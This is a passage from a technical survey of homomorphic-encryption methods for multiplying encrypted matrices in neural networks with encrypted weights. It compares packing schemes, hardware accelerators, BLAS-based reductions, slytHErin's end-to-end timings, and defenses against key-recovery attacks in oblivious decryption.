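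Without the shifted copies, the two fully connected layers would need five ciphertexts instead of 272, and the model would be about 95 MB smaller. But Jiang and colleagues expected the larger layer would then take about 36.8 seconds instead of 20.8. The last layer needs fewer copies because its matrix is shorter. The provider pads it to 16 rows and stacks it four times to fill a 64 × 64 block, so the cloud computes only 16 products and uses a few extra rotations to add up the partial results.

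Jiang and colleagues compare these times with those of CryptoNets, an earlier system that ran a similar network with readable weights. CryptoNets took 570 seconds for a batch, but its batches were so large that this averaged only 0.07 seconds per image. The system with encrypted weights was 20 times faster at returning a first answer but about six times slower per image. The comparison shows little about how much encrypting the weights slows the network, because the two systems also differed in their packing, encryption scheme and layer sizes. To match CryptoNets, Jiang and colleagues chose settings that an attacker would need about 2⁸⁰ operations to break. Recent systems generally aim for 2¹²⁸, which would make the times longer.

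### Filling spare slots with copies

Aikata and Sinha Roy, in *Secure and Efficient Outsourced Matrix Multiplication with Homomorphic Encryption*, use a different arrangement, which reduces the number of levels to two. This matters because a mask uses up as much depth as a full product in libraries such as OpenFHE. They repeat each column of A across a whole matrix and each row of B down a whole matrix. In the 2 × 2 example, the two products are

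(1, 1, 3, 3) ⊙ (5, 6, 5, 6) and (2, 2, 4, 4) ⊙ (7, 8, 7, 8),

and their sum is again (19, 22, 43, 50). With only d² slots, this takes more rotations than the 2018 method. But if the ciphertext has d³ slots, all d products fit next to one another, and the host multiplies only once. In the example, it would multiply (1, 1, 3, 3, 2, 2, 4, 4) by (5, 6, 5, 6, 7, 8, 7, 8), rotate the result by four slots and add.

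The host can make all the copies by repeated doubling, so the number of rotations grows with the logarithm of d. The table compares the methods for two encrypted d × d matrices.

| Method | Rotations | Ciphertext–ciphertext products | Levels | Rotations for d = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonals, one column at a time | d(d − 1) | d² | 1 | 992 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 3d + 5√d | d | 3 | about 124 |
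| The same, with d weight copies encrypted in advance | d + 2√d | d | 2 | about 43 |
| Aikata and Sinha Roy, d² slots | 2d(1 + log₂ d) − 2 | d | 2 | 382 |
| Aikata and Sinha Roy, d³ slots | 5 log₂ d | 1 | 2 | 25 |

If one of the matrices is unencrypted, the last method needs only 3 log₂ d rotations, or 15 for d = 32. An owner who lays out the copies before encrypting the weights would need the same number. This means storing d copies of every weight, so storage grows by a factor of d, as it does with the shifted copies of Jiang and colleagues.

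This method needs more slots, which limits it to small matrices. At ring degree 2¹⁶, two 32 × 32 matrices fill all 32,768 slots, and Aikata and Sinha Roy multiplied them in 7.88 seconds on a laptop processor. The time rose to 17.4 seconds for 64 × 64 matrices, where only eight copies fit, and to 157 seconds for 128 × 128 matrices, where only two fit.

Spare slots can also hold other matrices. Jiang and colleagues interleaved sixteen pairs of 16 × 16 matrices and multiplied them all in about the time one pair takes, which cut the time per product from 2.5 seconds to 0.16. A server with many queries can fill the slots with different inputs in this way, but copies are more suitable when a user is waiting for a single answer.

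### The encrypted products inside transformers

Encrypted transformers multiply two encrypted matrices in their attention step, even when the weights are unencrypted. Garimella and colleagues used the d²-slot arrangement for this step in GPT-2, a small language model. With 64 tokens of input, the encrypted matrix product took between 67 and 172 seconds. It took longer when the ciphertexts had more levels left, because their coefficients were longer.

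*MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of rotations by choosing compatible packings. It runs BERT-base, a 12-layer model, on encrypted texts of 128 tokens. Each ciphertext holds one column of the activation matrix for 256 texts. *MOAI* interleaves the texts, putting the first token of every text first, followed by the second token of every text, and so on, so one rotation by 256 slots moves each text by one token.

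When the weights are readable, this column packing needs no rotations, because each output column is a sum of input columns, each multiplied by one weight. Avoiding rotations with encrypted weights would require copying each weight into every slot of its own ciphertext, as Jiang and colleagues did with their filters. A single 768 × 768 matrix in BERT would then take 589,824 ciphertexts.

In the attention step, the host multiplies a matrix Q by the transpose of a matrix K, and both are encrypted. If qᵢ and kᵢ are their columns, diagonal j of the result is

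D_j(QKᵀ) = Σ qᵢ ⊙ ρʲ(kᵢ).

*MOAI* packs the inputs by columns and produces a result packed by diagonals. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions, leaves that packing unchanged. The host can then use the diagonal method to multiply by a third encrypted matrix, V, which gives a result packed by columns again, ready for the next layer. Other systems use rotations to convert between packings at these points. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) gives *MOAI* as its example of judging a packing over a whole chain of operations, since a fast method for one product may leave its result in a form that the next step cannot use.

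Averaged over the 256 texts, each layer needs 834 key switches for its matrix products, compared with 1,874 in THOR and 1,407 in Powerformer, two earlier systems. All 834 come from the two products in attention. Baby-step giant-step helps little there, because the diagonals are encrypted and the host has to shift them with rotations. Zhang and colleagues count about 140 rotations for each column of V, compared with about 22 for a readable matrix. A host with enough memory could shift the diagonals once and reuse them for every column, but they do not assume this in their count.

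Their timings give a rough idea of how much a second encrypted factor slows multiplication. On one GPU, computing Q, K and V from readable weights took 10.2 seconds per text for about 2.7 billion multiplications of individual numbers. Computing QKᵀ at almost the same level took 8.55 seconds for 151 million, so each multiplication took about 15 times as long when both factors were encrypted. The product with V runs when the ciphertexts have few levels left, and each of its multiplications took about four times as long as one in the readable-weight product that follows. Rotations slow down considerably as the modulus grows, which probably explains much of the difference. The slowdown could be smaller for encrypted weights than for attention, because the weights' owner can rearrange them in advance.

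### FAME: hardware for two encrypted matrices

Most hardware for homomorphic encryption is designed for unencrypted weights. In *FAME* (2025), Xu, Kannan and Prasanna describe what they believe is the first accelerator for multiplying two encrypted matrices. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, and uses a version of the 2018 method that also accepts rectangular matrices.

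For square matrices, their procedure needs d ciphertext–ciphertext products, 8d − 2 rotations and three levels. For d = 64, that is 510 rotations, more than twice as many as in the optimized method of Jiang and colleagues. But each rotation takes less work, because a technique called hoisting does the first part of the key switch only once for all rotations of the same ciphertext.

The main obstacle is memory. At the largest settings tested, with a ring degree of 2¹⁶ and a modulus of 1,693 bits, one ciphertext takes up 27 MB. Keeping all the intermediate results on the chip would take about 255 MB, but the chip has only 43 MB. An ordinary processor therefore keeps moving ciphertexts to and from external memory. FAME divides each ciphertext into slices, one for each of the small primes whose product is the modulus. It performs all the rotations on one slice before starting the next, which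 reduces the memory it needs to about 29 MB.

Xu and colleagues tested twelve combinations of matrix shapes, with sides of up to 64, 128 or 160 depending on the encryption settings. FAME was on average 221 times faster than the best of four published methods running on a 32-core server. It multiplied two 160 × 160 matrices in about three seconds, 1,337 times faster than the server.

The FAME times come from simulations of the finished circuit design. The server times come from the researchers' own versions of the published methods, and they imply that the server needed more than an hour for the 160 × 160 product. Aikata and Sinha Roy multiplied 128 × 128 matrices in less than three minutes on a laptop processor. Their settings differed, but a better program for the server would probably narrow the gap with FAME. FAME also requires each matrix to fit into one ciphertext, which limits matrices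 to 181 × 181 at these settings. The host would have to split larger matrices into blocks, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work.

FAME rearranges both matrices for every product. If one of them held fixed weights, the owner could encrypt the shifted copies in advance and avoid half of the rotations. For a 160 × 160 matrix, however, that would mean 160 ciphertexts of up to 27 MB each, or up to about 4.3 GB in total. The chip would have to fetch them from external memory for every product, and FAME gets much of its speed from avoiding such transfers.

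## Matrix multiplication timed with one and with two encrypted operands

Rotations take up so much of the running time in these packing methods that the effect of encrypting the second matrix is hard to isolate. Bae and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They reduced an encrypted matrix product to a few ordinary matrix products, which a standard library can compute, and timed products with one and with two encrypted matrices on a single thread of the same processor.

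The library implements BLAS, a set of linear algebra routines that dates from 1979 and that programmers still tune for new hardware. Earlier encrypted methods could not use BLAS. Bae and colleagues cite a system, adapted from the 2018 method of Jiang and colleagues, that took 3.8 seconds on twelve cores to multiply an unencrypted 256 × 256 matrix by an encrypted 256 × 8 matrix. BLAS multiplies unencrypted matrices of the same sizes in about 20 microseconds on one thread.

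### Ciphertexts as ordinary matrices

Bae and colleagues put the numbers into the coefficients of the message polynomial instead of into slots, so a ciphertext holds N numbers instead of N/2. Multiplying a polynomial by the secret key s is the same as multiplying its list of coefficients by an N × N matrix, which they call Toep(s). Its columns are the coefficients of s, X·s, X²·s and so on.

If N ciphertexts encrypt the columns of a matrix M, with their a-parts collected in A and their b-parts in B, the N decryption formulas combine into one:

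Toep(s)·A + B ≈ M (mod q).

Multiplying both sides on the right by a readable matrix U gives

Toep(s)·(A·U) + B·U ≈ M·U (mod q).

This has the same form as before, so A·U and B·U together are an encryption of M·U, and the host needs no key switch.

Here is an example with N = 2 and s = 1 − X, leaving out the errors and the modulus. Toep(s) has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Let M have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let A have the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). B then has to have the rows (−2, 1) and (2, 3). If U has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the host computes

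A·U = (5, 6), (17, 20) and B·U = (−3, −4), (31, 36).

The key holder multiplies A·U by Toep(s), which gives (22, 26) and (12, 14), and adds B·U. The result is (19, 22) and (43, 50), which is M·U.

Liu and Zhang proposed this reduction in 2022 but reported no server timings. Bae and colleagues made it faster in two ways.

The entries of A and B have up to 54 bits, too many for BLAS to multiply exactly in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. An error in A·U would grow during decryption, when the secret key multiplies it, so the host splits A into three matrices of shorter numbers and calls BLAS once for each. The lowest bits of B contain only noise, so one improvement is to round B and call BLAS once for it, which makes four calls in total. U needs no splitting because its entries are short.

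The other improvement, the shared-a format, applies to matrices with more rows than the ring degree. With 16,384 rows and N = 4,096, each column takes four ciphertexts. These normally have different a-parts and the same secret key, but in the shared-a format they have one a-part in common and a different secret key each. A then has a quarter as many rows, so computing A·U takes a quarter of the work. The host converts ordinary ciphertexts to this format by merging the a-parts of pairs of ciphertexts, then of pairs of pairs, using key switches at each stage. Converting back takes one key switch per ciphertext.

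### Why two encrypted matrices need a transpose

If S is Toep(s) and the host has column-by-column encryptions of two matrices, M ≈ S·A + B and M′ ≈ S·A′ + B′, then their product contains the term S·A·S·A′. The host can't compute this term because it doesn't know the S between A and A′, and it can't move that S because the order of matrix multiplication matters. Multiplying two single ciphertexts avoids this problem because polynomials can be multiplied in any order, so both copies of s can be moved to the end.

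The host therefore converts M′ to a row-by-row encryption, which puts the secret matrix on the right:

M′ ≈ F·Sᵗ + G,

where Sᵗ is the transpose of S. The product is now

M·M′ ≈ S·(AF)·Sᵗ + S·(AG) + (BF)·Sᵗ + BG.

AF, AG, BF and BG are ordinary matrix products that contain no secrets, so the host can compute all four with BLAS. Two of the terms still have Sᵗ on the right, but AF·Sᵗ looks like a row-by-row encryption whose b-part is zero. The host transposes it into the column form S·D₀ + D₁, and in the same way turns BF·Sᵗ into S·D₂ + D₃. Substituting these gives

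M·M′ ≈ S²·D₀ + S·(D₁ + D₂ + AG) + (D₃ + BG).

This is the matrix version of the three-part ciphertext from multiplying two ordinary ciphertexts. The host relinearizes it with one key switch per column.

If M′ holds weights, the owner can encrypt it row by row from the start, which saves one of the three transposes. This also lets the host multiply an N × n matrix by an n × N matrix for any n up to N.

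### Transposing an encrypted matrix

To transpose a matrix, the host has to turn N ciphertexts that each hold a row into N ciphertexts that each hold a column. *Ciphertext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication* (Park, 2025) introduced a way to do this with N key switches. A direct approach needs N², or about 17 million for N = 4,096.

Both approaches rely on isolating one coefficient of a polynomial. Replacing X by an odd power of X shuffles the coefficients and changes some of their signs, but leaves the constant term unchanged. When the host adds up the results of all N such replacements, every other term cancels. With N = 2, for example, replacing X by X³ turns m₀ + m₁X into m₀ − m₁X, and the sum of the two is 2m₀. To isolate another coefficient, the host first multiplies by a power of X that moves it into the constant position.

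Each replacement needs a key switch, just as a rotation does. All N rows need the same N replacements, so Park combines the rows first instead of making every replacement separately for each row. The host mixes the N ciphertexts into N combinations, makes one replacement in each, and mixes the results again to obtain the columns. Mixing takes only additions and multiplications by powers of X, and a divide-and-conquer procedure reduces the number of additions from about N² to about N log N.

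The N replacements use N different switching keys, which in Park's implementation took up 436 MB at N = 4,096 and 1,960 MB at N = 8,192. A version that uses less memory stores only four keys and repeatedly turns one of them into the next key it needs. This reduced the keys to 1.57 MB at N = 8,192 but increased the time to multiply two encrypted matrices from 596 to 672 seconds.

### Timings for square matrices

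The table shows the times Bae and colleagues measured for multiplying d × d matrices. When one matrix is encrypted, it lists times with and without the estimated time for converting to the shared-a format and back. A network would need this conversion if its other steps used ordinary ciphertexts. At d = 4,096, no conversion is needed because the matrix is no larger than the ring degree.

| d | One encrypted | One encrypted, with conversions | Both encrypted | Ratio | Ratio with conversions |
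|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 6.78 s | 6.78 s | 41.2 s | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 8,192 | 32.4 s | 46.6 s | 245 s | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 16,384 | 176 s | 239 s | 1,710 s | 9.7 | 7.1 |

A second encrypted matrix therefore makes the product roughly five to ten times slower. Part of the slowdown comes from computing four matrix products instead of two, which alone would double the time. When both matrices are encrypted, the host in these tests also calls BLAS three times per product instead of two, without the rounding shortcut for B, so the calls triple from four to twelve. Transposes account for most of the remaining slowdown. They took 41 percent of the time at d = 4,096 and 21 percent at d = 16,384, because the work of transposing grows more slowly than that of multiplying.

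The slowdown nevertheless appears to get worse for larger matrices because only the tests with one encrypted matrix used the shared-a format. Without that format, Bae and colleagues would expect the largest of those products to take about 400 seconds instead of 176, and the ratio would be about 4.3 instead of 9.7.

For encrypted weights, the ratios that include conversions are more useful, but they are slightly too high because they count a transpose that the host can skip if the owner encrypts the weights row by row. That transpose takes 5.6 seconds at d = 4,096 and 117 seconds at d = 16,384. Leaving it out would lower the three ratios to about 5.3, 4.7 and 6.7.

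If the host prepares readable weights in advance by computing special switching keys, each product needs only one BLAS call, but the activations must be in a different version of the shared-a format. Converting them takes 10.5 seconds at d = 4,096, which is longer than the whole product takes without preparation. Preparation would save a little time if several weight matrices multiplied the same activations, as they do at the start of a transformer's attention step.

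The results were also less accurate when both matrices were encrypted. Bae and colleagues measured the worst error in any entry relative to the largest entry of the result. This error was about one part in 12,000 (13.4 to 13.7 bits) with one encrypted matrix and between one part in 550 and one part in 300 (9.1 to 8.3 bits) with two. They used the same modulus for both kinds of product, which left little room for the errors that key switches add. Other settings would give a more accurate result. In Park's earlier tests, multiplying two encrypted 4,096 × 4,096 matrices was accurate to 18.7 bits but took 85.2 seconds on a similar processor. Park compares this time with 17.1 seconds for one encrypted matrix, 1.47 seconds for none, and an estimated 19 hours or more for the 2018 method.

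Bae and colleagues summarize their results as a 4- to 12-fold slowdown compared with unencrypted arithmetic. These figures match the number of BLAS calls, four with one encrypted matrix and twelve with two, but leave out the transposes. Multiplying the rounded B by U takes a single BLAS call, so its time approximates that of an unencrypted product. By that measure, a complete product of two encrypted matrices takes 17 to 23 times as long as an unencrypted one, which is still a small slowdown for homomorphic encryption.

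Bae and colleagues ran all of these tests on ciphertexts with only one level left, to keep the modulus small. A network would therefore have to bootstrap soon after each product.

### Weights in the RGSW format

Transposes are worthwhile only for large products. Multiplying an N × N matrix by a single vector takes about N² multiplications, and transposing the matrix takes more operations than that. For this case Bae and colleagues use a different method, in which the host receives two encryptions of the matrix:

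S·A₀ + B₀ ≈ p·M (mod pq),

S·A₁ + B₁ ≈ p·M·S (mod pq).

This is a matrix version of the RGSW format, a ring-based form of an encryption scheme that Gentry, Sahai and Waters published in 2013. The vector v is encrypted in the usual way, as S·a + b ≈ v. The host can then use the formula

p·M·v ≈ (p·M·S)·a + (p·M)·b ≈ S·(A₁a + A₀b) + (B₁a + B₀b).

The host computes the four matrix–vector products on the right, adds them in pairs and divides by p. The result is an ordinary encryption of M·v. The host doesn't have to transpose or relinearize, because the encryption of p·M·S already includes the S that would otherwise be left in the middle of the product. The extra integer p limits the error, as P does in relinearization.

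The same formula works when v is a matrix of many vectors. But p makes the numbers longer. In the tests, pq had about 94 bits, and each of the four products took five BLAS calls, for a total of 20 instead of 12.

This format suits encrypted weights because the weights don't change between queries. The owner can make both encryptions once and send them to the host, although they need more storage than an ordinary encryption. A host that has only an ordinary encryption of a square matrix could convert it, but this takes two transposes and further key switches at an even larger modulus, which would be far too slow for a single vector.

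The table gives the times for an encrypted d × d matrix multiplied by different numbers of encrypted vectors.

| d | One vector | A small batch | d vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.882 s | 1.44 s (64 vectors) | 42.6 s |
| 8,192 | 4.35 s | 6.47 s (64 vectors) | 291 s |
| 16,384 | 10.5 s | 19.0 s (128 vectors) | 1,270 s |

At d = 4,096, a batch of 64 vectors takes only 1.6 times as long as one vector. This matters for language models because, when they read a prompt, they multiply each weight matrix by the vectors for all the tokens at once. When they write an answer, they normally produce one token at a time, and each token needs its own pass through all the weights. Some of the time for small batches goes into converting numbers between formats, and Bae and colleagues think a more careful program could reduce that conversion time.

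For square products, this method takes about as long as the transpose method at d = 4,096 and somewhat longer at d = 8,192. At d = 16,384 it is faster, because it can use the shared-a format for both matrices. Its results are accurate to at least 17.2 bits in every test, so encrypting the weights does not have to cause the loss of accuracy seen with the transpose method.

These times exclude format conversions. The tests at d = 4,096 also used a ring degree of 4,096, which is too small to convert the ciphertexts accurately afterwards. A network that continues computing on the result would probably need a ring degree of 8,192, which would take longer.

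### The missing baseline for a single vector

Bae and colleagues also time the product of a matrix and a single vector when only the matrix is encrypted. At d = 4,096 this takes 0.427 seconds, about half of the 0.882 seconds it takes when both are encrypted. If the matrix holds weights, the first test corresponds to an encrypted model running on plaintext data, as in the first layer of a network hosted by the client. The difference between the two times is then the time added by encrypting the data, not the weights. The same applies to their times for small batches.

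The right baseline would be a readable matrix multiplied by an encrypted vector, which the paper describes but does not time. The RGSW method can also handle this case, because the host can use p·M as B₀ and set A₀ to zero. This leaves three matrix–vector products instead of four, so by this count encrypting the weights would add about a third to the work. The real difference could be larger, since a host with readable weights could use a faster method, such as packing the weights by diagonals.

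### Matrices smaller than the ring degree

The reductions work best when the matrix dimensions are at least as large as the ring degree, which must be at least 4,096 for adequate security and accuracy. The weight matrices of large language models are often big enough. Bae and colleagues give main dimensions of 4,096 for LLaMA-7B and 18,432 for PaLM 540B. The matrices in smaller networks are below this size, as are those that transformers multiply inside each attention head.

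For a matrix with d rows, where d is less than N, Bae and colleagues split each polynomial into shorter ones of degree d. B then has d rows, but A still has N, because the encryption's security depends on the full ring degree. With d = 64 and N = 4,096, computing A·U takes 64 times as much work as computing B·U. If both matrices are encrypted, the largest of the four products multiplies a 4,096 × 64 matrix by a 64 × 4,096 matrix, which takes 4,096 times as much work as multiplying two 64 × 64 matrices.

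Even when only one matrix is encrypted, the slowdown is much greater at small sizes. In *Plaintext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication and FHE Bootstrapping*, Bae, Cheon and colleagues (2024) took 0.31 seconds to multiply two 256 × 256 matrices, one of them encrypted. BLAS would need less than a millisecond if neither were encrypted, judging by Park's time for an unencrypted product at d = 4,096.

*Fast Batch Matrix Multiplication in Ciphertexts* (Cheon, Kang and Lee, 2025) processes many small matrices together to fill the space that a single one would waste. The method uses an inverse Fourier transform to combine the numbers in the same position of every matrix into one polynomial, and these polynomials become the entries of a single larger structure. Multiplying two such structures multiplies every pair of matrices in the batch, and the reduction to BLAS still works.

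They multiplied 128 pairs of 64 × 64 matrices in 0.20 seconds with one matrix in each pair encrypted, and in 1.08 seconds with both encrypted. The second time is 5.4 times the first, close to the ratio Bae and colleagues found for much larger matrices. Earlier methods took 240 times as long with one encrypted matrix and 52 times as long with two.

Cheon and colleagues also multiplied an encrypted 64 × 2,048 matrix by an encrypted 2,048 × 2,048 matrix in 7.5 seconds, 29 times faster than with Park's method. This is the same size of multiplication as applying a weight matrix to 64 tokens. The RGSW method took 1.44 seconds for 64 vectors and a matrix with four times as many entries. Differences in hardware and settings may explain part of the gap, but the RGSW method also benefits from the owner preparing the weights in advance. The batch method is more useful when both matrices change with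 every query.

### Keeping the numbers in slots

CKKS evaluates nonlinear functions on slots, while these reductions mostly work on coefficients, so a network that alternates between matrix products and nonlinear functions also has to convert between slots and coefficients. Bootstrapping already includes such a conversion, and Bae and colleagues therefore recommend computing the matrix products in the middle of bootstrapping. In 2024 they combined the two steps and estimated that, for readable matrices, bootstrapping with a matrix product included could process 41 percent more data in the same time than standard bootstrapping without one.

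Gentry and Lee designed an encryption scheme that avoids the conversion and also works for small matrices. Its messages are polynomials in two variables, X and Y. A polynomial a encodes a matrix A if its value at each pair of chosen points (ζⱼ, ζₖ) is the entry Aⱼₖ. If b encodes B in the same way, the host can form the sum

c(X, Y) = Σ a(X, Z)·b(Y, Z),

taken over all the chosen points Z. The value of c at (ζⱼ, ζₖ) is the sum of Aⱼₗ·Bₖₗ over all l, which is an entry of A·Bᵗ. So c encodes a matrix product.

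The scheme also avoids leaving a secret matrix between the two matrices being multiplied. The secret key s is a polynomial in one variable, and it appears in the sum as s(X) in one factor and s(Y) in the other. Neither depends on Z, so both can be moved outside the sum. The product then has four parts, the coefficients of 1, s(X), s(Y) and s(X)·s(Y), and each is an ordinary matrix product. A single key switch, which takes up to four times as much work as a normal one, turns the four parts back into a standard ciphertext. The host doesn't need any transposes. A third variable lets it process a batch of matrices at once and makes the matrix size more flexible.

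Gentry and Lee multiplied 16 pairs of 128 × 128 matrices on one thread of a desktop processor. This took 4.22 seconds when one matrix in each pair was encrypted and 11.58 seconds when both were, a ratio of 2.7. With FLINT, an optimized library for exact arithmetic, the times fell to 2.06 and 7.24 seconds and the ratio rose to 3.5. FLINT sped up the matrix products but not the key switch, which is needed only when both matrices are encrypted.

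The ratio between the two times falls as the matrices get larger. In a wider set of tests with FLINT, it was 4.9 for 8 × 8 matrices and 2.5 for 512 × 512 matrices, both with three levels. With nine levels, it was 6.4 for 16 × 16 matrices and 3.5 for 256 × 256. Matrix products take up a growing share of the time as size increases, so the ratio approaches two, because multiplying two encrypted matrices takes four products and multiplying with only one encrypted takes two.

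Graphics processors could widen the gap again. On an RTX 4090, the 16 fully encrypted products took 0.496 seconds, but the matrix arithmetic accounted for only 0.025 seconds of that. Gentry and Lee give no GPU time for products with one encrypted matrix, but these would probably be many times faster because they need no key switch. The transposes of Bae and colleagues raise a similar concern, because part of the procedure is harder to run in parallel than the matrix products.

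The main limitation of Gentry and Lee's scheme is the size of its ciphertexts. The smallest unit it can encrypt is n times as large as in an ordinary scheme, where n is twice the matrix dimension. In the test with 128 × 128 matrices, n was 256. A large weight matrix can be cut into enough blocks to fill such a ciphertext, but the activations from a single short query may leave most of it empty.

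## slytHErin: one network run with encrypted data, an encrypted model, and both

Encrypting both factors of a large matrix product instead of one makes it several times slower, but a network also has to evaluate activation functions and refresh its ciphertexts, which takes the same time whether or not the weights are encrypted. To measure the slowdown for a whole network, Intoci and colleagues ran one 50-layer network in all three arrangements slytHErin supports. Running an encrypted model on readable data took about 8 percent longer than running a readable model on encrypted data.

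### Repeated diagonals

slytHErin processes a batch of n inputs together. It packs the first feature of every input (for images, the first pixel), then the second feature of every input, and so on. It packs the weights by diagonals and repeats each weight n times, so that the weight lines up with the same feature in all n inputs. Rotating the inputs by n slots then moves the whole batch along by one feature.

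Suppose the inputs are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The packed inputs are (1, 3, 2, 4), and the repeated diagonals are (5, 5, 8, 8) and (7, 7, 6, 6). The host rotates the inputs by two slots and computes

(5, 5, 8, 8) ⊙ (1, 3, 2, 4) + (7, 7, 6, 6) ⊙ (2, 4, 1, 3) = (19, 43, 22, 50).

The outputs are (19, 22) for the first input and (43, 50) for the second. They are in the same order as the packed inputs, so the next layer can start without rearranging them. But the owner has to choose the batch size before encrypting the weights, and with a batch of 585 every weight fills 585 slots.

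slytHErin halves the number of products by using complex numbers, which CKKS slots can also hold. It packs two input numbers a and b as a + bi and the matching weights c and d as c − di. The real part of their product is ac + bd, which is the sum the layer needs. In the example, (1 + 2i)(5 − 7i) = 19 + 3i, and 19 is the first output. The host then removes the imaginary part by adding the complex conjugate and halving the result. This also works with encrypted weights, because the owner can combine them in pairs before encrypting.

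slytHErin also turns convolutions into matrix products. A 2 × 2 filter that moves over a 3 × 3 image becomes a 4 × 9 matrix, in which each of the four filter weights appears four times and the other 20 entries are zero. If a matrix is too large for one ciphertext, slytHErin splits it into blocks that several processor cores can handle at once.

### Decrypting a prediction without seeing it

Ren and colleagues describe a simple way for a client to get its answer from an encrypted model, where the model's owner decrypts the prediction and sends back the label. The owner therefore learns the answer, which slytHErin's oblivious decryption prevents.

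Let the encrypted prediction be (a, b), with a·s + b ≈ m, where s is the owner's key and m is the prediction. The client generates a throwaway key t and encrypts zero under it, giving a pair (a′, b′) with a′·t + b′ ≈ 0.

1. The client sends (a, b + b′) to the owner and keeps a′ and t.
2. The owner computes a·s + b + b′ ≈ m + b′ and sends back the result. It learns nothing about m, because b′ looks random to anyone without t.
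3. The client adds a′·t, which cancels b′ and leaves m.

In this basic form, the protocol would let even an honest-but-curious client recover the owner's key. The client made b′ itself, so it can subtract b′ exactly from the owner's reply and obtain a·s + b, including the error. It also knows a and b, so it can usually solve for s, the only unknown, and then decrypt every weight.

Li and Micciancio introduced this kind of attack on CKKS in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*. They tested it against four major software libraries and quickly recovered the complete key with high probability. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* lists two remedies: adding random noise to the decrypted result and rounding it. An owner can add noise even to a masked result. In *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors* (2021), Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and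 colleagues use noise about 2⁶⁴ times as large as the existing error for 128-bit security. The prediction then needs a much larger scale to stay readable. Intoci and colleagues do not mention added noise in their description of oblivious decryption, but a real deployment would need it.

Noise does not help against a dishonest client that submits encrypted weights in place of a prediction. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack in *SONNI*, which describes a client colluding with a separate server. The attackers can repeat the attack until they have the whole model.

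In Sperling and Kulkarni's defense, the owner hides test inputs in secret slots of the client's encrypted data, along with a secret function for the server to apply to them. The owner helps decrypt the prediction only if the client can show that the test results are correct. For a model with 32,000 parameters, the tests reduce the batch capacity by 0.2 percent, and Sperling and Kulkarni put the chance of failure at about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸. But the owner has to insert the tests into an encrypted input, so a slytHErin client that keeps its data readable on its own machine would have to stop doing so to use this check.

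### The 50-layer test

The test network has about one million weights and classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. Intoci and colleagues ran it on machines with 12-core processors and 256 GB of memory, with settings for 128-bit security. Encrypted inference lowered accuracy by about 2 percent.

| Arrangement | Images in the batch | Total time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data, plaintext model | 585 | 2,496.83 s | 4.26 s |
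| Plaintext data, encrypted model | 585 | 2,699.75 s | 4.62 s |
| Both encrypted, key shared by three parties | about 293 | 613.52 s | 2.09 s |

The paper says that encrypting the model made the network about 7 percent slower, but the times in its table give 8.1 percent. The lower figure may come from dividing the 203-second difference by the longer time, which gives 7.5 percent.

The baseline, slytHErin's run with a plaintext model, was fast for its time, so the added work doesn't look small merely because the baseline was slow. The network's design comes from *Programmable Bootstrapping Enables Efficient Homomorphic Inference of Deep Neural Networks*, by Chillotti, Joye and Paillier, who ran it with TFHE. Intoci and colleagues give their best time as 37.69 seconds per image, almost nine times as long as slytHErin took with a plaintext model. Much of slytHErin's advantage probably comes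 from its large batch.

### How slower products affect the whole network

Let f be the share of the running time that a network with readable weights spends on multiplying by those weights. If encrypting the weights makes these products s times slower and changes nothing else, the new running time, as a multiple of the old one, is

T = (1 − f) + f·s.

Solving for f gives f = (T − 1)/(s − 1). Bae and colleagues measured a slowdown of about six for a large matrix product. Using that as s, with slytHErin's T of 1.08, gives f = 0.08/5, or about 1.6 percent. This is only an illustration, because the value of s comes from a different system and much larger matrices. Even with s = 2, f would be only 8 percent.

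The activation functions partly explain why the share is so small. The 50-layer network is similar to a 20-layer one in which Intoci and colleagues replaced the activation function with a polynomial of degree 63. Each multiplication can at most double the degree, so evaluating this polynomial takes at least six multiplications in a row. These multiplications take just as long whether the weights are readable or encrypted. They also use up levels much faster than the weights do, so the host has to bootstrap more often.

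The slytHErin results do not separate bootstrapping from other work, but measurements of another system suggest how much time it can take. In *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Biswas, Chartier and colleagues (2025) timed three image classifiers in Orion, a framework that encrypts the data but not the weights. Bootstrapping took 62 to 85 percent of the running time. The remaining 15 to 38 percent included rotations and activation functions as well as multiplying by weights.

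The share is larger, 51 to 68 percent, in the networks that Peng and colleagues examined. The table shows the formula's result for each of these shares.

| Share of time spent on weight products | T if products take twice as long | T if products take six times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (slytHErin, assuming s = 6) | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 15% (Orion, lowest upper limit) | 1.15 | 1.75 |
| 38% (Orion, highest upper limit) | 1.38 | 2.90 |
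| 51% (Peng and colleagues, lowest) | 1.51 | 3.55 |
| 68% (Peng and colleagues, highest) | 1.68 | 4.40 |

The figures in the last two rows are probably too high, because computation with the weights can include rotations, which do not necessarily become slower when the weights are encrypted. Even so, a network that spends half its time on weight products would slow down far more than slytHErin's did.

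### Why the run with both encrypted was fastest

The run with both the data and the model encrypted took less than a quarter as long as either of the other two. In that run, three parties shared the secret key and refreshed the ciphertexts together instead of using ordinary bootstrapping, so the shorter time doesn't mean that encrypting more saves time.

Mouchet and colleagues describe the method for BFV and say that it is easy to adapt to CKKS. Each party i holds a share sᵢ of the secret key, and the shares add up to s. To refresh a ciphertext (a, b) that encrypts m, the parties choose a new public random polynomial a′, and each party makes up a random mask Mᵢ. Each party then publishes two values, with a small error added to each:

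sᵢ·a − Mᵢ and Mᵢ − sᵢ·a′.

Adding all the values of the first kind to b gives approximately m − M, where M is the sum of the masks. Adding all the values of the second kind to that gives a new b-part, which together with a′ forms a fresh encryption of m. For example, if m is 20 and the masks are 6, 9 and 3, the parties see only 20 − 18 = 2, and they add the 18 back in encrypted form. Nobody can work out m without knowing all the masks, so m stays protected as long as one party keeps its mask secret.

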